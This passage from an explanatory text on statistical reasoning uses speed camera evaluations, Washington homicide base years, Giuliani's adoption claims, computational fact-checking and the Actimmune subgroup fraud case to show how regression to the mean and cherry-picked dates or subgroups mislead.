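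If 1,000 equally dangerous stretches of road average four serious collisions every three years, and collisions are independent, about 111 of the roads will have seven or more in any given three years. Those 111 will average 7.8. If the authorities then put cameras on them, they can expect an average of four collisions per road over the next three years, a fall of nearly half, even if the cameras have no effect. In this example r is zero, because the roads' collision counts differ only by chance. Real roads also differ in how dangerous they are, so only part of the excess over the average disappears.

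*The national safety camera programme*, the official evaluation by Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues, covered 38 areas up to March 2004. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010), a review for a British motoring charity, compared the evaluation's results with two corrections for regression to the mean. The table shows the percentage fall in people killed or seriously injured, after allowing for national trends.

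| Type of site | Uncorrected | Corrected using similar roads | Corrected using earlier years | Allsop's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera, urban | 47% | 30% | 29% | 35–40% |
| Fixed camera, rural | 62% | no estimate | 50% | 30–50% |
| Mobile camera, urban | 35% | 10% | 13% | 15–30% |
| Mobile camera, rural | 34% | no estimate | 12% | 15–30% |

The correction using similar roads estimates a site's normal collision rate as a weighted average of its own recorded rate and the rate on comparable roads. This is the regression formula rearranged, since μ + r(x − μ) equals rx + (1 − r)μ. The hard part is deciding which roads are comparable. Allsop quotes an analyst who said he would "gladly allow for regression" to the mean if given "an appropriate mean".

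The evaluators matched roads on traffic, length and number of junctions. But engineers and police had picked the camera sites partly for their history of speed-related collisions, so Allsop thinks they were probably more dangerous than the matched roads. If so, less of the excess was due to chance, and the correction understates the cameras' effect. The correction also used only 216 urban sites, and two-thirds of those with fixed cameras were in Staffordshire, where results were unusually poor.

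For the other correction, Allsop had figures from four areas for the three years before the baseline. At their sites, 757 people were killed or seriously injured in those years and 910 in the baseline years. Given the national decline, he would have expected about 681 in the baseline years, so about a quarter of the baseline total seems to be due to chance. These areas were not a representative sample either, but the two methods give similar answers for urban sites.

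The speed measurements do not depend on a casualty baseline. Average speeds at fixed urban sites fell by about 16%. The number of people killed or seriously injured varies roughly with the cube of speed, and 0.84³ is 0.59, which implies a fall of about 41%. At mobile rural sites, where speeds fell by only 2%, the same calculation gives a fall of 6%, far below the uncorrected 34%.

An earlier trial in West London avoided the problem by counting casualties across the whole road network, where stretches with high counts by chance and those with low counts should balance out. It found a net reduction in serious casualties, relative to the rest of London, equal to about 6.4% of the serious casualties on the area's trunk roads.

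Allsop concludes that cameras saved around 1,000 people from death or serious injury in the year to March 2004. The uncorrected figures exaggerated this benefit, and at mobile urban sites they may have made it look more than twice as large as it was. Uncorrected comparisons remained in use, and Transport Scotland acknowledged that the annual bulletins on its 400-odd camera sites, published since 2010, had not allowed for trend or regression to the mean.

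### Washington's best and worst years

On 11 August 2025, President Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington, D.C. His executive order, *Declaring a Crime Emergency in the District of Columbia* (2025), cited a "precipitous rise in violent crime". The White House's *FACT* (2025) reported 27.3 homicides per 100,000 residents in 2024, compared with 13.9 in 2012. Mayor Muriel Bowser replied that there was no spike and crime was going down, according to The Republic's *FACT FOCUS*.

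The homicide counts below come from the Metropolitan Police Department's *2026 Year-to-Date Crime Comparison* (2026), except the 2003 count, which comes from a city government chart in CJCC's *2008-2024 Violent Crime Trends*. There were 187 homicides in 2024.

| Base year | Homicides | Change to 2024 | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 248 | −25% | The city is safer than it was two decades ago |
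| 2008 | 186 | +1% | Little has changed |
| 2012 | 88 | +113% | Homicides have more than doubled |
| 2019 | 166 | +13% | Homicides are still above their pre-pandemic level |
| 2020 | 198 | −6% | Homicides are slightly below their level early in the pandemic |
| 2023 | 274 | −32% | Homicides are falling fast |

Between 2003 and 2023, the city had its fewest homicides in 2012, the year the White House measured from, and its most in 2023, the year used by people who stressed the recent improvement. A comparison that starts in any year from 2006 to 2019 shows a rise, while one that starts in 2003–2005 or 2020–2023 shows a fall.

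Both base years are defensible. Comparing 2024 with 2023 is the usual year-on-year comparison, though some of a 32% fall after such a bad year is probably regression to the mean. The Washington Examiner's *As Dems tout ‘lower crime rates,’ DC’s homicides are still much higher* accepts that crime was falling but calls the claim "very misleading", because homicides were still more than double their 2012 level. That is a fair reason to want more context, and 2012 shows that the city can have far fewer homicides. But it doesn't support Trump's statement, quoted in Dale's *Fact check* (2025), that the situation "is getting worse, not getting better", because homicides can be well above their 2012 level and still be falling. PBS's *Fact-checking Trump’s claims about homicides in D.C* (2025) reports 99 homicides in 2025 by August, against 112 at the same point in 2024.

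The two sides also used different measures. PBS quotes a Justice Department statement from January 2025 that violent crime was at its lowest in over 30 years. Homicides, however, were higher in 2024 than in any year from 2009 to 2019.

Averaging several years reduces the influence of a single extreme year. The 2024 total was 45% above the 2009–2019 average of 129 and about 17% below the 2020–2023 average of 225 that Remapping Debate (2025) uses. Anyone choosing these periods has also seen the data, but dropping 2012 or 2023 would not reverse either result.

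Homicides fell to 127 in 2025. Subtracting the August totals leaves 28 for the rest of 2025 and 75 for the rest of 2024, a much steeper fall than before the emergency. This is consistent with the federal intervention having helped, but homicides were already falling, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the intervention's effect from that trend. In 2026 the direction of change again depends on the measure. By 16 October, homicides were down 28% on the same period of 2025, while total violent crime was up 12% because recorded assaults with a dangerous weapon had risen 41%.

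The accuracy of the police data is a separate question. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the department put a district commander, Michael Pulliam, on leave in May 2025 after the police union claimed that supervisors were manipulating crime figures. According to PolitiFact (2025), a White House spokesman cited his suspension as a reason to distrust the city's statistics. Homicides are probably harder to hide or reclassify than assaults. If the police undercounted homicides only in 2024, the true rise since 2012 was larger than the table shows and the true fall since 2023 was smaller. If they missed the same proportion every year, both percentages are still correct.

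## Rudolph Giuliani's adoption figures and testing a claim by moving its dates

Averaging over several years protects a comparison from one extreme year, but someone still has to choose the years. At a Republican presidential debate on 3 May 2007, Rudolph Giuliani said that adoptions in New York City "went up 65 to 70 percent" when he was mayor. FactCheck.org replied in *Republican Candidates Debate* (2007) that the net increase over his whole tenure was 17%. His campaign stood by the higher number. In FactCheck.org's follow-up, *Levitating Numbers*, Jackson (2007) explained that both sides were using the same official counts.

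Giuliani was mayor from January 1994 to December 2001. The city counts adoptions by fiscal year, and his first budget covered fiscal 1995, which began in July 1994.

| Fiscal year | 1989 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoptions | 1,000 | 2,312 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 3,750 | 3,100 | 2,700 | 2,650 | 1,800 |

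Only the 1994 count, from National Review (2007), is exact. *On Detecting Cherry-picked Trendlines* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2020) gives approximate counts for 1996–2002. The figures for 1989, 1995 and 2006 are estimates calculated from published percentages. The 1995 estimate is consistent with a report by City Limits, a New York news outlet, that adoptions stayed between 3,600 and 4,000 a year in the five years before fiscal 2000.

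Giuliani's figure came from comparing total adoptions in 1996–2001 with the total in 1990–1995. (Jackson labels the later period 1996–2002 but also calls it six years.) Comparing other periods gives very different results.

| Comparison | Change in adoptions |
|---|---|
| 1989 with 1994 | more than doubled |
| His eight fiscal years with the eight before | +133% |
| 1994 with 1997, the peak | +73% |
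| 1990–1995 with 1996–2001 | +66.5% |
| 1994 with 2001 | +17% |
| 1994–1997 with 1998–2001, his two terms | −1% |
| 1996 with 2002 | −26% |

The campaign chose its dates around January 1996, when Giuliani created the Administration for Children's Services, an agency meant to protect children and encourage adoption. It compared the six years after that with the six years before. In *That's one way to slice the numbers. There are others* (Tobin, 2007), aides said that six-year blocks smooth out single-year fluctuations. They also said that a backlog of foster children had produced an early spike, and that adoptions in Giuliani's last two years were still higher than under his predecessor, David Dinkins.

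Most of the growth came before the agency existed. If adoptions had stayed at the 1995 level for the next six years, the same comparison would have shown a rise of about 70%, so the campaign's 66.5% is not evidence that adoptions rose after 1996. They did rise for one more year, then fell for the rest of Giuliani's tenure.

Still, Giuliani could have chosen a more flattering comparison. His baseline included fiscal 1995, when he was already mayor and adoptions were already high. His campaign later moved that year to his side of the comparison and got the 133%. At a debate in December he said 135%, which *Creative math by an abortion-rights mayor* (Adair and Tobin, 2007) rated "Mostly False". Tobin had rated the earlier claim half true.

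National Review made a cruder comparison between the 2,312 adoptions in 1994 and a cumulative total of 27,949 "between then and 2001". A cumulative total grows every year, even when annual adoptions are falling.

Falling adoptions do not show that the agency was failing, either. Its spokeswoman told City Limits that the drop in fiscal 2000 followed a sharp dip in the number of children entering foster care in the mid-1990s. The share of waiting children who were adopted would be a better measure of the agency's work. Jackson took no position on whether Giuliani or the agency had affected adoptions.

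### Rerunning the claim

Fact-checkers found the alternative periods by hand. Wu, Agarwal and colleagues (2014), in *Toward Computational Fact-Checking*, used Giuliani's claim to show how a computer could do it. They treated the claim as a database query with three adjustable settings: the length of each period (w), the final year of the later period (t), and the number of years between the ends of the two periods (d). The query returns the ratio

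q(w, t, d) = (adoptions in the w years ending in t) / (adoptions in the w years ending in t − d).

Giuliani's claim corresponds to the query q(6, 2001, 6), which gives a ratio r₀ of 1.665. The computer reruns the query with other settings and compares each new ratio r with r₀. The strength of the new result is r/r₀ − 1, so a negative number means the new dates weaken the claim. Comparing Giuliani's two terms gives a ratio of 0.99 and a strength of −0.41.

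Some settings, such as 13-year periods or dates in the 1970s, make little sense for judging Giuliani's record as mayor. Wu and colleagues therefore weighted each setting by the product of its naturalness and its relevance. New York mayors serve four-year terms, so lengths and gaps divisible by four got a higher naturalness score (e, or about 2.7, instead of 1), and those divisible by eight got a higher one still (e², or about 7.4). Relevance falls along a bell curve as the settings move away from the original ones, and it falls fastest for the final year because Giuliani's time in office ended in 2001. Under this scheme, a comparison of his two terms gets over six times the weight of the comparison he actually made.

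Because Giuliani had not said which years he meant, Wu and colleagues first had the program search for sensible periods that gave a rise of 65% to 70%. The top result compared 1991–1994 with 1998–2001, skipping the three years in between, and the second was the pair of periods the campaign had used. They then searched for sensible periods that weakened the claim, and the top result was the comparison of his two terms.

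They also tested a 2010 television advertisement for Jim Marshall, a Democratic congressman from Georgia, which said he voted with Republican leaders 65% of the time. The figure measured how often he agreed with John Boehner in 2010 alone. Starting the count in 2009, 2008 or 2007 lowered it to 60%, 57% or 54%, respectively.

### Fairness, robustness and uniqueness

A list of counterexamples does not show how typical they are. *Computational Fact Checking through Query Perturbations* (Wu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the paper, defines three scores for that purpose. The scores are based on an imagined fact-checker who picks settings at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

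Fairness is the average strength of the results this fact-checker would get. A score of zero means the original claim is typical, a negative score means it overstates the change, and a positive score means it understates the change.

Robustness counts only the results that weaken the claim:

robustness = exp(−average of s²),

where s is the strength of a weaker result, and zero for a result at least as strong as the original. A score of 1 means that no change of dates weakens the claim. Giuliani's claim does better on fairness than on robustness, because dates that make his record look better offset some of those that make it look worse.

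Uniqueness is the share of all possible settings that give a weaker result, counting each setting equally. High uniqueness supports a claim that a congressman stands out from his colleagues, but it is a warning when the claim describes a general trend, because few other dates would have shown a trend as strong.

The sales critic's claim of a 3% fall from year 3 to year 6 is a small test of these measures. With the five possible starting years weighted equally, its fairness is −0.09, its uniqueness is 80% and its robustness is 0.99. The robustness score looks nearly perfect even though sales rose from each of the other four starting years. The formula depends on how much the ratio changes and gives no extra weight to a change of direction, so a claim can score high when most starting years give the opposite result, as long as the changes are fairly small, as they are here.

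### The support score

Asudeh and colleagues, who include two members of the earlier team, proposed a simpler measure that does depend on direction when the claim does. Someone first decides which start and end points are acceptable. The support for a statement is then

support = (acceptable pairs for which the statement holds) / (all acceptable pairs).

Their example of a badly supported statement is that northern summers are colder than winters. In 2012, the temperature in Ann Arbor, Michigan, averaged 58°F on 18 August and 66°F on 15 March, so one summer day was colder than one winter day. Moving either date by a few days can reverse the result, and the statement would have very low support across all pairs of summer and winter days.

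For the sales series, "sales have fallen" is true from one of the five starting years, so its support is 20%. "Sales have risen" has 80% support. The method can also find a more informative statement, such as the narrowest range of changes that covers a given share of the comparisons. For 80% of the starting years, that range is a rise of 4% to 16%.

A computer can check every pair of dates in a short series almost instantly. The number of combinations grows quickly with daily data or periods of varying length, so much of the research is about searching them efficiently or estimating the score from a random sample. *MithraDetective* (2020) describes an interactive tool that calculates support and suggests better-supported statements. *On Detecting Cherry-picked Generalizations* extends the scoring from dates to levels of aggregation, where a true statement about a whole population can hide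 large subgroups that contradict it.

### Who decides which dates are acceptable?

The adoption figures suggest that choosing acceptable dates can be difficult even for an expert in the subject, to whom Asudeh and colleagues leave the choice and who they say will find it easy. The statement "adoptions rose while Giuliani was mayor" can be tested by comparing each earlier year in office with each later one. It holds for about half of the 28 pairs if his years are 1994–2001, but for only about a quarter if they are fiscal 1995–2002, the definition that Jackson and the campaign both accepted. Moving the window by one year removes 1994, which had fewer adoptions than any later year in office.

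FactCheck.org's own figure has the same weakness. The 17% rise matches the counts for 1994 and 2001, but comparing fiscal 1995 with fiscal 2002, the first and last years under Jackson's definition, gives a fall of about a quarter.

Weighting the dates can also skew the result, depending on how the weights are chosen. Under Wu and colleagues' rules, comparing Giuliani's eight years with the eight before would get more than seven times as much weight as comparing his two terms with each other. The eight-year comparison is essentially the one behind the campaign's 133%, and it was missing from their analysis only because their yearly data began in 1989. Giving extra weight to multiples of four and eight is sensible, but it would have made one of the most flattering comparisons look like one of the most natural.

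Someone defending a claim can also choose which dates to accept. Support for "sales have fallen" is 20% if all five starting years count, 33% if only years 2 to 4 do, and 100% if only year 3 does. Using year 3 alone may still be correct, for instance if the question is about a price rise at the end of that year. Low support shows that a claim depends on its dates, but the reason for choosing those dates determines whether that is a fault.

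Starting the period at a real event helps only if the event matches the claim. Giuliani said "when I was mayor", which points to the start of his term or his first budget. The creation of the children's agency suits a claim about the agency. A politician can usually choose from several such events, and some are responses to the figures, as Connecticut's speeding crackdown was. If the date of a change is unknown, change-point analysis can search for it and correct for having tried many dates. A support score does not make that correction, and it is not a p-value. Neighbouring periods share most of their years, so a hundred agreeing comparisons may all depend on the same unusual year.

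A sensible compromise is to keep the date chosen for a good reason and vary everything else. In every year from 1995 to 2002, adoptions were 15% to 73% higher than in 1994. Compared with 1996, they were higher for three years and lower from 2000 onwards. Giuliani could fairly have said that adoptions stayed above their level in the year he took office, but he had much less basis for crediting the new agency with a lasting rise.

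### Fixing the periods by rule

Regulators can avoid arguing about each claim by prescribing the periods in advance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does this in its marketing rule for investment advisers, adopted in December 2020. An adviser who advertises a portfolio's performance must show its returns over one, five and ten years, with equal prominence, and the periods must end no earlier than the most recent calendar year-end. If the portfolio hasn't existed for one of these periods, the adviser must show its return since it began. Private funds are exempt from this requirement. Advisers can add more favorable periods, but they can't substitute them for the required ones.

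Under a similar rule for mayors, Giuliani would have had to report that adoptions at the end of fiscal 2001 were down 13% over one year and 25% over five. He would also have reported a rise of more than 17% over ten years, since adoptions had been rising steadily before 1994. Readers would have seen both the long rise and the recent fall, without anyone having to decide which was more representative.

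Fixed periods start and end on arbitrary dates. Suppose a fund loses 37% in one year and then gains 8% in each of the next ten. After nine good years, its ten-year return is 2.3% a year. After the tenth it is 8% a year, because the bad year has dropped out of the window. The fund performed no differently in that last year, but the adviser can time a campaign to start just after it. The one- and five-year returns don't include the old loss either.

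The Commission's rule sets fixed periods, but it also requires advisers to be "fair and balanced" in choosing which results to include and how to present time periods, which again requires somebody to judge which comparisons are reasonable.

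## The Actimmune press release and subgroups chosen after the results

An analyst who has seen the results can choose which people to compare as easily as which dates. In August 2002 InterMune, a Californian drug company, announced in a press release that its drug Actimmune (interferon gamma-1b) had cut deaths by 70% in patients with mild to moderate idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The death counts behind that figure were accurate. In 2009 a jury convicted the company's chief executive, W. Scott Harkonen, of wire fraud over the press release.

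Much of the detail comes from *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Verrilli, Raman and Rao, 2013), which the government filed when Harkonen asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. The brief is the prosecution's account, although it is based largely on trial testimony and the findings of two lower courts.

### A trial that missed its primary endpoint

Actimmune already had approval for two rare childhood diseases. An Austrian study of 18 people had suggested that it might also help with pulmonary fibrosis. CADTH, a Canadian health technology agency, describes a follow-up in which estimated five-year survival was 78% with interferon and 17% without. InterMune then ran a trial that randomly assigned 330 patients to Actimmune or a placebo. Treatment would cost about $50,000 a year per patient, and Harkonen told his sales staff that the drug could bring in a billion dollars.

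A trial's primary endpoint is the outcome its planners name in advance as the main test of the treatment. InterMune's trial used progression-free survival, which is how long patients lived without their lungs getting worse. The plan also ranked ten secondary endpoints by clinical relevance and listed eight exploratory ones. Survival was seventh of the ten, partly because the planners feared there would be too few deaths to analyse reliably.

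The disease progressed in 46.3% of patients on Actimmune and 51.8% of those on placebo, a difference with a p-value of 0.52, according to BioCentury's *Actimmune misses hurdle, but gains gold* (2002). None of the ten secondary endpoints was significant at the 0.05 level either, though survival had a p-value of 0.084. The published report, *A placebo-controlled trial of interferon gamma-1b in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Raghu, Brown and colleagues, 2004), gave death rates of 10% on the drug and 17% on placebo, and concluded that a worthwhile survival benefit "could not be ruled out". Michael Crager, InterMune's chief biostatistician, suggested to Harkonen that the data might justify a new trial with survival as its primary endpoint.

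### Slicing the data

Crager also looked at survival among patients with relatively good lung function. This was a post hoc subgroup, meaning one chosen after seeing the results. The p-value was 0.024. Harkonen then had him divide the patients into mild, moderate and severe cases. No precise definitions were generally accepted, so InterMune chose the boundaries itself. Finally, Harkonen asked him to combine the mild and moderate cases.

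| Patients | Deaths on Actimmune | Deaths on placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 16 of 162 | 28 of 168 | 0.084 |
| Better lung function | 3 of 90 | 12 of 92 | 0.024 |
| Mild and moderate | 6 of 126 | 21 of 128 | 0.004 |
| Severe | 10 of 36 | 7 of 40 | not reported |

The counts in the first row are calculated from the published percentages, and those in the last row by subtracting the third row from the first, so they could be off by one. The 92 patients in the second row were most likely the placebo patients in the same subgroup, although the brief says they had worse lung function. Leaving out 76 patients with severe disease cut the p-value from 0.084 to 0.004. More of these patients had died on the drug than on the placebo. Thomas Fleming, the biostatistician who chaired the trial's outside monitoring committee, told the jury that this was not what one would expect from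 a drug that helped people live longer.

According to the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States v. W. Harkonen* (2013), Harkonen had said he would "cut that data and slice it" until he got the results he was looking for. He had requested the last analysis just "to see what that did to the p-value". He sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only some of the post hoc analyses because he did not want the company to seem to be looking repeatedly for a better result. An FDA official told him there was no way to give the survival data a meaningful p-value after the primary endpoint had failed.

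### The press release

The company headlined its press release "InterMune Announces Phase III Data Demonstrating Survival Benefit of Actimmune in IPF". It claimed a 70% reduction in mortality for patients with mild to moderate disease, with a p-value of 0.004. It called the benefit statistically significant and forecast peak sales of $400 million to $500 million a year.

InterMune admitted in the release that the trial had missed its primary endpoint. But it did not mention that all ten secondary endpoints had failed too, or that it had found the subgroup by reanalysing the data. Doctors and investors could not look this up, because no trial data were public. A reader would naturally have taken 0.004 for the result of a single planned test.

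BioCentury, a trade publication, wrote a few days later that missing the primary endpoint usually dooms a drug but might not in this case, since the drug had increased survival. Longer follow-up soon weakened even the survival result for all patients. BioWorld reported five months after the press release that 26 of the 162 patients on Actimmune had died, compared with 36 of the 168 on placebo. The p-value had risen to 0.17, and InterMune's shares fell 19.6% in a day. The company still pointed to its subgroup analyses, and its sales force kept using the press release.

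### A new trial in the same kind of patient

The most reliable way to check a post hoc finding is to test it on new patients. InterMune paid for such a trial, called INSPIRE, which enrolled only people with mild to moderate disease and made survival the primary endpoint. *Effect of interferon gamma-1b on survival in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (King, Albera and colleagues, 2009) reports that 80 of the 551 patients on the drug had died (15%), compared with 35 of the 275 on placebo (13%). The death rate over time was 1.15 times as high on the drug (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.71, p = 0.497).

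InterMune (2007) stopped the trial on the advice of its monitoring committee because the survival result had crossed a preset boundary for lack of benefit. The interval is compatible with a reduction in deaths of up to 23%, but not with anything close to 70%. Patients on the drug were also more than twice as likely to report a flu-like illness (36% against 16%).

Before INSPIRE, a meta-analysis that pooled several studies had found a large reduction in deaths, with a p-value of 0.0003. But King and colleagues point out that 85% of its patients came from InterMune's first trial, so it mostly counted the same deaths again. They concluded that INSPIRE's results refuted the earlier subgroup finding, although they added that the results might not apply to advanced disease, because they had enrolled fairly healthy patients. The meta-analysis had suggested a benefit in advanced disease too, but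 in InterMune's first trial more of the severe patients had died on the drug than on the placebo.

### Fraud or scientific opinion?

The jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud but acquitted him of misbranding the drug. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and fined him $20,000. *First Amendment Argument Fails in Appeal of Wire Fraud Conviction* (Walsh, 2013) reports that the sentence also included community service, and the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Conviction and Sentence in InterMune Pharmaceutical Marketing Fraud Case* (2013) reports that he was barred from federal health programmes for five years.

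The prosecution did not dispute the death counts. It argued that Harkonen had used them to claim something they could not show, by presenting a result found by searching the data as the finding of a double-blind trial. Fleming compared the p-value to a marksman's hit on a target, which means little unless one knows how many shots he took. Prosecutors also had evidence of intent, because Harkonen had kept the company's clinical staff from reviewing the release and let its general counsel believe they had reviewed it.

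Harkonen's lawyers told the Supreme Court that he had drawn a conclusion from accurate data. According to SCOTUSblog's *Harkonen v. United States*, they asked whether such a conclusion can be fraudulent when scientists may reasonably disagree about it. SCOTUSblog lists supporting briefs from the drug industry's trade association, a patients' group, law professors, and a group of scientists and academics. The scientists included Kenneth Rothman, the epidemiologist who had argued in 1990 against adjusting for the number of tests. On this view, no p-value marks the point where proof begins, and how far to discount a post hoc finding is a matter of judgement.

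In *Matrixx*, a 2011 case about a cold remedy, the government had argued that reports of side effects could matter to investors even without statistical significance. Harkonen used this argument against the government when he asked for a new trial. *The Matrixx Motion in U.S. v. Harkonen*, a post on the lawyer Nathan Schachtman's blog, is sympathetic to his argument. But a company that must disclose a possible harm is in a different position from one that announces weak evidence of a benefit as established.

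The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2013. It held that a statement can be fraudulent without being "literally false", and that the trial had concerned Harkonen's presentation of the results, not his scientific methods. A former InterMune statistician had testified that post hoc analyses were a scientifically sound way to generate hypotheses, but that he "winced" at how conclusive the press release sounded. The judges also noted that Harkonen had presented his best evidence, expert declarations, only at sentencing. According to Verrilli and colleagues, those experts had said at most that a survival benefit was a defensible inference from inconclusive data.

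Stanford Law School's *U.S. v. Harkonen* (2013) advised scientists not to worry much about the precedent, because the jury had to find that Harkonen intended to deceive. Schachtman thought the verdict was inconsistent with the latitude companies get in securities cases.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2013. Harkonen tried again in 2018, this time citing a guide to p-values that the American Statistical Association had published two years earlier. Steven Goodman, who with Richard Royall had proposed the likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence, filed a supporting brief, arguing that the guide showed the statistical theory behind the conviction to be "demonstrably false". Mayo (2020), in *My paper, “P values on Trial” is out in Harvard Data Science*, replies that Harkonen's defenders left out the guide's fourth principle, that selective reporting makes p-values "essentially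 uninterpretable". She concedes that they have some basis for their view, since the guide also mentions alternatives to p-values that some researchers use, and some of those take no account of how many subgroups an analyst tried.

That concession helps Harkonen less than it seems to. Even a likelihoodist who sees only the result a company chose to release has to ask how the company chose it, and InterMune left that out of the press release. His supporters were right that a doctor in 2002 could reasonably have suspected a survival benefit. If InterMune had written "suggesting" instead of "demonstrating" and described the search, the announcement would have been honest with the same numbers. Whether leaving out the search should be a crime is a separate question. The court refused the second petition too, and in January 2021 President Trump gave Harkonen a full pardon.

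### Aspirin and the signs of the zodiac

The best-known warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks, published in the *Lancet* in 1988. Its main result for aspirin is widely accepted. Over five weeks, 9.4% of the patients on aspirin died of heart or circulatory causes, compared with 11.8% of those on placebo. The researchers then divided the patients by star sign.

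| Star sign | Deaths on aspirin | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 (11.1%) | 147 (10.2%) |
| All other signs | 654 (9.0%) | 869 (12.1%) |

Aspirin appeared to slightly harm people born under Gemini or Libra and to work very well for everyone else. The researchers did not believe this, but printed it to show that readers should be cautious about the paper's other subgroup results.

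Subgroups contain fewer patients than the whole trial, so chance affects their results more. InterMune's mild to moderate group had 27 deaths. With so few, a difference in the drug's favor could be significant at the 5% level only if no more than eight of the deaths were among patients on the drug, a reduction of at least 57%. Any significant result in the drug's favor would therefore look like a very large benefit, whatever the true effect.

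Analysts can also divide patients in many ways. Twelve star signs make 66 possible pairs, and a medical trial records age, sex, weight, smoking, other drugs and dozens of laboratory values. Each division an analyst tries raises the chance of a false positive. A measurement such as lung capacity has no natural dividing line, so an analyst can shift the threshold until a few deaths that weaken the result fall on the other side.

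### Comparing the subgroups with each other

A drug can work equally well in two groups and still show a significant benefit in only one, though people often cite such a result as evidence that it works in one group and not the other. Suppose a drug works equally well in men and women, and a trial with equal numbers of each has an 80% chance of detecting the effect overall. The chance of detecting it in each sex separately is only about 50%, so about half of all such trials will find a significant benefit in only one sex.

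The right comparison is between the two effects. A test of interaction asks whether they differ by more than chance would explain. If d₁ and d₂ are the estimated effects in the two groups, and SE₁ and SE₂ their standard errors, the test statistic is

z = (d₁ − d₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

For trials that count deaths, statisticians usually measure the effect as the logarithm of the odds ratio (the odds of dying on the drug divided by the odds on placebo). In ISIS-2 this was 0.09 for patients born under Gemini or Libra, with a standard error of 0.12, and −0.33 for patients born under the other signs, with a standard error of 0.05. The difference between the two groups has a z of about 3.1 and a p-value of about 0.002.

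So the star signs pass the test easily. But the formula assumes that someone chose the groups before seeing the data. Even if aspirin works equally well for everyone, an analyst who picks the two signs with the worst results and compares them with the other ten will get a z of about 2.1 on average, which is significant. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the observed p-value by 66, the number of possible pairs, which raises it to about 0.12.

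The Actimmune subgroup result also passes the uncorrected test. The counts for severe patients and for the rest give an interaction p-value of about 0.01. In this case, nobody can say exactly what to multiply that value by to correct for the search, because the boundaries could have gone almost anywhere and InterMune kept looking until it got the result it wanted. An interaction test is good at exposing weaker claims that rest only on significance in one group, but it doesn't detect whether someone went looking for the groups.

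It also misses many real differences. In a trial divided into equal halves, the difference between the effects in the two halves has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect takes four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect. A non-significant interaction is weak evidence that a drug works equally well in everybody.

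### The plan and the ICEMAN criteria

A trial's plan shows whether researchers chose a subgroup in advance. InterMune's plan had no mild to moderate group, and survival was far down its list of endpoints. But outsiders could not easily have checked this when the press release came out in August 2002. The trial began in April 2000, but its entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, appears to date from October 2002. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered at the start. Even now, a registry entry may list the endpoints but leave out the planned subgroups, so the full protocol is the better document to check.

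In 2020 Stefan Schandelmaier, Matthias Briel and colleagues published a checklist called ICEMAN, short for Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses. ("Effect modification" means that a treatment's effect depends on some characteristic of the patient.) For a single trial it has five questions:

1. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference beforehand?
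2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does a test of interaction suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
4. Did they test only a few characteristics, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the characteristic is a continuous measurement, did they avoid arbitrary cut-off points?

The user then rates the claim's credibility as very low, low, moderate or high. On the third question, an interaction p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 still counts against the claim, and the p-value must be 0.005 or less to count strongly in its favour. Two answers that count strongly against a claim usually limit it to low credibility.

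The Actimmune claim does badly on these questions. InterMune had not predicted that milder cases would benefit more, it ran repeated analyses without adjusting for them, and it chose its own cutoffs on a continuous scale. The Austrian study was at best evidence that the drug worked, not that it worked better in milder disease. The Gemini and Libra finding fully satisfies the third question, at 0.002, but fails the first two and the fourth.

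ICEMAN depends on judgement, and careful readers may disagree about what counts as earlier evidence or a small number of tests. Its advantage over a p-value is that most of its questions are about how the researchers arrived at the subgroup.

### How subgroup claims turn out

Most published subgroup claims would do poorly on such a checklist. In *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials*, Sun, Briel and colleagues (2012) examined 64 claims about trials' primary outcomes and found that 54 met four or fewer of the ten criteria on an older list.

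In *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues (2017) collected 117 subgroup claims from the abstracts of 64 trials. Only 46 were supported by a significant test of interaction. Of those 46, researchers had planned 13 in advance and adjusted one for multiple testing. Wallach and colleagues looked for later trials or meta-analyses that had checked the 46 findings. They found attempts for only five, and none confirmed the difference.

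Five is a small number, and some of those differences could still be real, because later studies may also have too few patients to detect an interaction. The other 41 claims are probably more troubling. InterMune at least paid for the trial that proved it wrong, but most subgroup claims stay in the literature untested.

### A subgroup that held up

Doctors who ignored every subgroup would sometimes give patients useless drugs. Cetuximab and panitumumab treat bowel cancer by blocking a cell-surface receptor that signals cells to grow. KRAS is a protein further along the same signalling pathway. Some mutations leave it permanently switched on, so blocking the receptor should make no difference.

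In 2006, Astrid Lièvre and colleagues tested the tumours of 30 patients who had taken cetuximab. They found KRAS mutations in 13 of the 19 whose cancer had not responded and in none of the 11 whose cancer had responded. On its own, this was no stronger than many subgroup findings that later failed. But it implied a definite prediction that others could check using stored tumour samples from randomised trials that had already finished.

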